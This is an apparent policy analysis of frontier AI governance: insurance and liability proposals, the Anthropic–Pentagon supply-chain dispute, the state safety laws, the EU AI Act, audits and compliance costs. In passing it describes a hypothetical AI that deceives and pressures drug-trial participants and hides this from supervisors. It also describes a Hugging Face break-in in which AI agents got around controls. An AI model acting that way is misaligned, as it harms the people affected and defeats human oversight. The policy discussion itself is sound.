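Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurer can reduce overall harm only if companies were taking too little care to begin with. Insurers have less room to improve safety when a product harms its buyers, who can take their business elsewhere. They have more when a rare disaster would harm strangers, because customers won't prevent it, and neither will the fear of lawsuits if the company couldn't pay the damages.

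Frontier AI has several of the problems that Trout (2026) thinks an insurer could correct. Companies are racing for customers, their founders tend to be optimists, and each company's safety research partly benefits its rivals. A serious accident at one company could also turn the public against all of them. Trout's paper, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes a comparison with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to count their benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does.

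Trout doubts that the market will produce such an insurer on its own and proposes a law requiring AI companies to insure against catastrophes, but not routine risks. Ideally, the companies would form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders, and pay premiums based on their risk and level of activity. No single company could control its board. If the companies refused to form a mutual, the government could push insurers to offer the cover through a joint pool. The law would also bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive moves money within the company without giving any outsider a reason to object to a dangerous launch.

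The precedent is nuclear power, where American insurers rate and inspect plants through a joint pool and a mutual. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, despite having very little data. Critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold since then, and Trout gives the insurers much of the credit. Government inspectors also worked in those plants, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

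CSIS points out that America has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one federal regulator, while thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model and suffer from the same fault. This is a good objection to copying nuclear insurance for every business that uses AI, but a weaker one to Trout's mutual, which would cover a few developers that are as easy to list as reactors.

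Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The company didn't fund the research, and Trout finished it before joining. A legal requirement to buy insurance would probably expand AIUC's market, though a single mutual for the largest developers might take business from it.

### The example of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, expect AI insurers to do little for safety. They base this on insurance against hacking. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed companies for ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance further attacks.

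Trout accepts part of this and describes another failing. After a break-in, insurers sometimes sent lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This could save the insurer money in court while leaving the company just as easy to hack.

Trout says cyber insurers have recently improved. Many used to rely on a long annual questionnaire, but they now scan their customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic protections that every customer must have. CSIS is more pessimistic and says cyber insurers never acquired the tools to see inside their customers' security. Even by Trout's account, the improvement came more than 20 years after the first policies. AI companies now release several major models a year, so an insurer that learned that slowly would be assessing models that had already been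 replaced.

Trout suggests that insurers that can't tell a careful company from a careless one can still charge more to companies that are larger or whose AI is more widely used. The higher premiums should discourage some risky activity. That would slow the industry as a whole, but it would not give the company in the trillion-dollar example a reason to buy its precaution, because the company would pay the same premium with or without it.

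Schwarcz and Wolff reach different conclusions from Trout, but neither side expects insurers to discipline AI companies without help from the state. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, and Trout also wants transparency laws and clearer rules on who is liable.

### What insurers will cover in 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. CSIS reports that by the summer of 2026, more than 60 American property and casualty insurers had filed to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to reject any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it could deny a customer's claim merely because someone had accused the customer of using AI.

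The standard wording that most American insurers draw on has included optional AI exclusions since January. One excludes generative AI from cover for both physical injury and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one keeps the cover for physical injury, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Some insurers may never use them. AIG, for example, asked for permission to exclude AI but said it had no plans to do so.

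These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, while the companies that develop it cannot buy enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. One of them, AIUC, does set safety conditions. Its customers must meet a published standard for AI agents, and outsiders test them every quarter.

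Insurers usually rely on accidents happening separately, so that premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few. A fault in a popular AI model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from a single mistake. Insurers also can't see much of what they would be covering. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking skills, which was a sensible precaution but left insurers unable to judge the model for themselves.

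Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, think these worries are exaggerated. They argue that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a separate market will grow, as one did for hacking. They may well be right about chatbots that give customers false information, but their argument is less convincing for catastrophes. In the trillion-dollar example, if premiums equalled expected payouts, the company would need more than $200 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself, which is over 600 times what OpenAI reportedly has.

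A legal duty to insure could solve part of this problem, because an insurer could demand the precaution as a condition of cover, whatever the premium. But an insurer with $300 million at stake would expect to lose only $300,000 a year from this disaster, so it would have little reason to hire experts to look for the risk.

A group from AIUC, other insurance businesses and research organisations, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, has sketched a larger scheme. Private cover would pay the first $500 million or so, and an industry-financed fund would add tens of billions. CSIS would have the government back both, as it does for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A $30 billion fund could compensate the victims of quite a serious disaster. In the trillion-dollar example, though, the fund's expected loss would be $30 million a year, still only a tenth of what the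 precaution costs.

Weil objects to the nuclear model because it limits what operators must pay and leaves the public to cover the rest. That is tolerable if engineers already know how to run a reactor safely and the purpose is to compensate victims. Nobody yet knows how to make AI safe at every level of ability, so Weil wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

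### Should courts or regulators come first?

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by charging companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. In a hypothetical case, an AI system running a drug trial tricks and pressures people into taking part, then hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages. The company can pay these damages, but it could not have paid for the catastrophe itself.

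The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of case Weil has in mind, because the damage was modest but the failure behind it was alarming. However, American courts would find it hard to award punitive damages in such a case, because they normally require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. In the drug trial, the award is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks legislation could change both rules.

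The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. That is fair, but a regulator can act on a rough estimate by asking for another test, while an error of one percentage point in the jury's estimate would change the award by $10 billion. The scheme also depends on a near miss happening first, because damages awarded after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

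Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, the usual alternative, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A company that follows standard practice can feel safe from lawsuits under that rule, even if standard practice isn't good enough. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for better methods.

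In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability because courts deciding what care was reasonable can take into account the large benefits that AI models can bring to people who never pay for them. Ramakrishnan would also make it easier for victims to sue. If a model does something close to a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

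Yet Ramakrishnan thinks no version of liability is enough alone, because liability can discourage companies from investigating dangers and telling people about them, and the public depends on those companies to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants a government body or neutral experts with the power to ensure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt.

This problem is especially serious for Weil's proposal. Anthropic searched its records for break-ins after OpenAI's announcement and published what it found. If each discovery could have led to billions in punitive damages, its lawyers might have advised against looking. In the drug trial, the best evidence for the $2 billion award would be an internal memo that estimated the risk at 0.2%. A company that expected such a lawsuit would avoid writing that memo. A legal duty to run tests and report the results would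 make it harder for companies to stay ignorant on purpose.

Weil's proposal also includes some control before release. The law would require more insurance for more dangerous models, and a company that couldn't find an insurer or raise enough capital to cover itself couldn't release the model. Weil acknowledges that this is partly regulation. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the power to refuse a launch should belong to an insurer with its own money at risk or a public body that answers to voters. Insurers now sell so little cover that a strict requirement might amount to a ban.

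### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman suggests that the rest of the industry could also compensate victims. Under shared residual liability, if one company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier AI companies would have to pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, who help pay a bankrupt competitor's policyholders.

Suppose the company in the trillion-dollar example has four rivals, each also worth $100 billion. Together, the five companies expect to lose $500 million a year from the one dangerous model, so the $300 million precaution is worth buying. If each paid $60 million towards it, each would be $40 million a year better off. Victims of a disaster could collect up to $500 billion instead of $100 billion, though they would still bear the other $500 billion of the loss.

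The rivals would have good reason to watch one another. They might agree on safety standards, share tools for controlling AI, or set up a mutual like the one Trout proposes. Friedman would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary. Companies could also have less reason to race, because one company's recklessness would cost the others money.

To do this, companies would have to know what their rivals are doing. Anthropic won't show the design of its models even to METR, so it is unlikely to show them to OpenAI. Each company might also hope the others would pay for the precaution. And a disaster that bankrupted one AI company could sharply reduce the value of the rest, just when they had to pay.

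Each company's share of the bill would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from the company's computing power, model size and AI revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they measure a company's size better than its carefulness. A company that bought the $300 million precaution would owe the same share as before. Using results from outside safety tests would make the formula fairer but also give companies more to dispute.

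A company might take more risks if it knew its rivals would help pay for harm it caused. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the company at fault spend everything it has first. Society might sometimes prefer to keep that company running, for example because only its staff know how to contain the model, and its rivals could then lend it the money and recover it over time. The plan depends on courts holding the company at fault liable, so it can only supplement liability law.

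### Contracts that limit what customers do

AI companies can also reduce harm by restricting how customers use their models. A usage policy might forbid customers from using a model to develop weapons, and the company can cut off those who break it. This only works if the company notices the violation and is willing to lose the business.

Contracts can also move the cost of an accident to the customer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for some copyright claims. A business that paid $1 million in that period and lost $50 million because of a faulty model would recover at most $1 million. The limit gives the customer a strong reason to be careful, but it gives OpenAI less reason to find faults that only OpenAI could fix. Other people who are harmed can still sue because they never agreed to these terms.

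The commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. The version for national security agencies has much weaker safeguards, which record risk scores that Anthropic can't see and can't intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits on military use were only written terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the military did with Claude, so it had to trust the military to comply.

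### When the customer is the Pentagon

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also said AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

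The Pentagon held that the government, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools may safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. There is a reasonable case for this, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive, and commanders need to know that their equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

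An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also use government powers against the supplier. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, or he might use emergency powers to make it comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

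Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results under different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What creates the risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation of a product |
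| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after banning it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found that the government had broken the law by going much further.

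The appeals judges didn't dispute the California court's conclusions, but the law before them was broader. They saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would train a later version to refuse military tasks. In April, the same court had declined to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

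Under this reading of the law, the government might apply the label to any software company that can send updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could use it against any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. This reading also puts AI companies in a difficult position, because a restriction that exists only in the contract depends on the customer's honesty, while one trained into the model may count as manipulation.

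CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the case, arguing that the judges had applied a law about hostile foreign actors to ordinary contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

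Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, although its valuation has reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since then. A smaller company that depended on government work would probably have given in. Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon can do. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A customer can escape a restriction in one company's contract by finding a more willing seller, while an act of Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

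## What does regulation require, and what does it cost?

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI have to decide what to require of companies that know far more about it than they do.

### Making companies follow their own plans

The simplest kind of safety law prescribes a method, such as a particular filter for a factory's chimney. A more flexible law sets a limit on smoke and lets each factory choose how to meet it. Both are hard to apply to frontier AI, because safety methods can go out of date within months and nobody can measure the risk reliably.

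Management-based regulation avoids some of this difficulty by making a company write and follow its own safety plan without prescribing the details. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) consider it most useful where companies differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure results. A food producer, for example, may have to work out where its products could become contaminated and write down how it will prevent this.

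In frontier AI law, the plan is a safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. Each company decides how to address these topics. One company could treat a model as dangerous once it gives a beginner useful help with making a virus, another only once it helps an expert, and both could satisfy the Act.

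The company must then follow the framework it wrote, and Illinois can fine it if it doesn't. The company can still lower its standards if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, as it did in February 2026, but it would have been legally required to explain why.

This approach saves the state a great deal of technical work, because the people who know a model best write the rules for it. But it also encourages them to write vague rules. A company that promises to run five named tests breaks the law if it skips one, so it has a reason to promise only "appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to break.

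### Four versions of the same idea

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. Its governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). After SB 53 passed, New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow it closely. Illinois lawmakers passed their own bill in May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July.

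The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. A separate Code of Practice explains in more detail how they can do this. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
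|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Presumed above 10²⁵; the European Commission can add others |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Yearly revenue over $500 million | Any company offering such a model in the EU |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; file an ownership statement | New York's duties, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly outside audit | Test models, assess and reduce severe risks, secure models, keep records |
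| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

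Lawyers' descriptions of New York's law differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people. Those figures match the bill New York passed in 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the amended act has nearly the same definitions as the other two states' laws.

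These laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model must contribute to it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so these laws would have done little to settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

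A short reporting deadline helps only if an event counts as an incident. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so under the Illinois definition, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents did get around some controls, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the other conditions were met. The European Code seems a better fit, since it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

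The AI Act also lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but Illinois has no comparable power. A large developer can't legally develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its ownership and paying a fee, but the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that reaches the revenue threshold later has 90 days to hire one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

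The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether other AI business would disqualify a consulting firm like Accenture.

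The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can make the auditor read material on its premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any significant departures and recommends improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The report names the individual auditors and explains their methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

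Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep a complete copy for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

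The audit would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which none of the company's agreements with its embedded evaluators covers. But the auditor would have less freedom to speak than METR has at Anthropic, because the Act gives the auditor no right to publish its findings or publicly dispute a redaction. Even the state is entitled only to the redacted report.

The audit also doesn't establish whether a framework is good enough. If a company's framework allows it to release a model that can help an expert build a weapon, the auditor could find that the company complied perfectly.

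Some of these terms came out of negotiation. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois lawmakers clarified the auditor's qualifications and the protection of company secrets after hearing from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety group and the state's own agency. They also delayed the start by a year and made clear that private citizens can't sue under the Act.

### The White House accord

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also includes an outside audit. It goes further than Illinois in one respect, since its auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work. The accord covers both the training and the release of models.

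But the accord is 308 words long, repeatedly uses "should" and sets no deadlines, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. It also has no penalties or means of enforcement (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

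A company that skipped its audit would break a public promise to the president, which could be embarrassing, but no court could fine it. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but still wants a law, arguing that the public could be in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

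### Congress and the states

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a law on frontier AI nor one that overrides state AI laws. The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation in other ways. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

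The administration has had more success with political pressure. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a frontier AI bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. A House committee passed it unanimously, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

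The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill would require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside review. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, says it would also let the government restrict a model in an emergency.

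The original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her version's chances there, but Trump would still have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

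Amodei proposed considerably stricter rules on 30 November. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most capable models, and the state could block training or use when a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

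Companies may be able to get uniform rules without waiting for Congress. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three state laws are so similar that OpenAI supports them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company that reports incidents within 72 hours everywhere will also meet California's deadline. All three states would accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard if one existed, though Illinois would do so only if that standard required audits at least as strict as its own.

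### What compliance costs

Most of the figures in circulation do not measure the cost of frontier safety rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in working out what safety frameworks cost for a few developers.

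European figures for ordinary AI products, by contrast, can understate the cost of regulating frontier AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems include software for sorting job applications. An audit of a company with thousands of employees and several unreleased models would cost far more.

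Neither Davis Wright Tremaine nor Levi and colleagues estimate the cost of complying with the Illinois Act, but an invented example can show how its share of revenue varies with a company's size. Suppose a company needs 25 extra employees at $400,000 each, pays its auditor $4 million and owes the state $1 million in fees. That comes to $15 million a year, or 3% of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. For OpenAI, whose annualized revenue NDTV Profit put at nearly $70 billion, it is about 0.02%.

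If five companies each paid $15 million a year, the total would be $75 million a year. With a possible harm of $50 billion, as in the earlier worked example, the law would break even if it lowered the yearly risk of a disaster by 0.15 percentage points. That seems achievable, but nobody has shown that publishing frameworks lowers the risk by this much. The extra cost may be less than $15 million for companies that already write such documents and hire outside evaluators.

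Illinois taxpayers will probably pay little, because the state estimates the cost of administering the Act each year and divides it among the large developers. Those fees may not cover some costs, such as those of a long lawsuit by the attorney general.

Delays would probably cost companies more than paperwork would. None of the three state laws makes a company wait for approval before a release. Amodei's waiting period would add paperwork and slow research, so it could cost many times more than those laws, though it might also do more for safety.

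The fines are small by comparison. OpenAI earns $3 million in less than half an hour, while the European fine, at 3% of its revenue, would be about $2.1 billion. In the invented example, a company that spent nothing on compliance and paid a single $1 million fine would save $14 million in the first year. That saving is not certain, because the company might face several fines and anger its customers and investors. Still, the European fine is much more likely to affect a company's decision whether to comply.

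### The burden on smaller companies

A cost that is trivial for OpenAI could keep a new rival out of the market. AI Central argues that turning the White House accord into law would favour its signatories, who already have the safety teams and board committees the accord describes. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, says differing state rules burden small businesses most.

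The frontier laws mostly avoid this by exempting small companies. A business that builds a product on another company's model has no duties under the Illinois Act unless it trains a frontier model itself, which can include heavily modifying an existing one. A company that trains one but earns less than $500 million must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't need a framework or audit. The Act's million-dollar fines apply only to large developers.

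The objection is stronger just above the threshold, where a company takes on the full set of duties while its revenue is still modest. The FRONTIER Act would make this step more gradual by applying its most demanding reviews only to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had also spent at least $10 billion developing AI over the previous three years.

Exemptions based on revenue can also be too broad. A start-up that had raised $10 billion from investors but sold nothing would not count as a large developer in any of the three states, no matter how dangerous its model was.

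### Which models fall under the threshold

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may now exclude some of the most capable AI models, though it was once a reasonable way to identify them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

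The Illinois law may cover more Claude models than that figure suggests, because it counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant modification. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave the same figure for a single training run, according to another Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a company used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the law would cover the model. California's law also adds up the stages, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*.

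Anthropic's revenue is well over $500 million, so training just one model above the threshold would make it a large frontier developer. It would then need a framework and a yearly audit. But the framework and release reports would have to cover only its frontier models, and the Act encourages companies to report incidents involving other models but does not require it. The Act would therefore not require a safety report for a new Claude model whose total training compute was below 10²⁶ operations, even if it was more capable than any rival's model.

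The European threshold is ten times lower, and computing power used to generate artificial training data can count toward it. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users. These rules make the European law harder to avoid, but they give officials more discretion and may cover older models that no longer pose unusual risks.

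Lowering the American threshold would help only for a while. OpenAI used less computing power for the main stage of training GPT-5 than for its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power.

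OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing voluntary limits on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general ability, while its o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

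### Regulating the company

Lawmakers could avoid much of this by deciding which companies to regulate instead of which models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggest a company's spending on AI research as one possible test. Spending is easier to check than the number of training operations, since companies already keep audited accounts, and it doesn't fall below a threshold just because a new method makes training more efficient.

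Many of the dangers also come from how a company behaves across all its models. Rules on staff authority, security and incident handling would have been relevant to the Hugging Face break-in whether the experimental model behind it took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train.

A company's size is still an imperfect sign of danger. A small company might find a much cheaper way to train a capable model, and a large one might spend billions on low-risk AI, such as systems that recommend films. The state laws already combine the two approaches. They use revenue to identify large developers, but only among companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and most duties still apply model by model.

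These thresholds become outdated more easily than the duties do. A company must review its framework every year and can add a new danger to it without waiting for lawmakers. But changing the Illinois threshold takes a new law, and the state agency's first recommendations for updating the Act aren't due until January 2029, two and a half years after the governor signed it.

A law could instead cover any company that spends above a certain amount on AI, and let an agency add smaller companies whose models are just as capable. To use that power well, the agency would have to know how capable these companies' models are, including unreleased ones.

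## Can public authorities find out what companies do and enforce the rules?

A public authority has to learn about an event before it can punish anyone for it. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 break-in itself, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents. State officials began asking questions after both companies had announced the break-in. After learning of an event, an authority still has to get a full report, investigate, prove that someone broke a law, impose a penalty and make sure the company changes what it does.

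| Step | What an authority can compel | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Very little, unless it has a right to test models | Alarms inside the company, victims who notice an attack, employees who speak up |
| Report | Reports of incidents that meet the law's definition | A company that noticed the incident and describes it honestly |
| Investigation | Documents, written answers, names of witnesses | Records that somebody kept |
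| Proof | Internal files and sworn testimony, through a court | Experts who can interpret them |
| Penalty | A fine or the surrender of profits, within legal limits | In the United States, usually a judge's agreement |
| Correction | A court order or, in the EU, the withdrawal of a model | A way to check that the company obeys |
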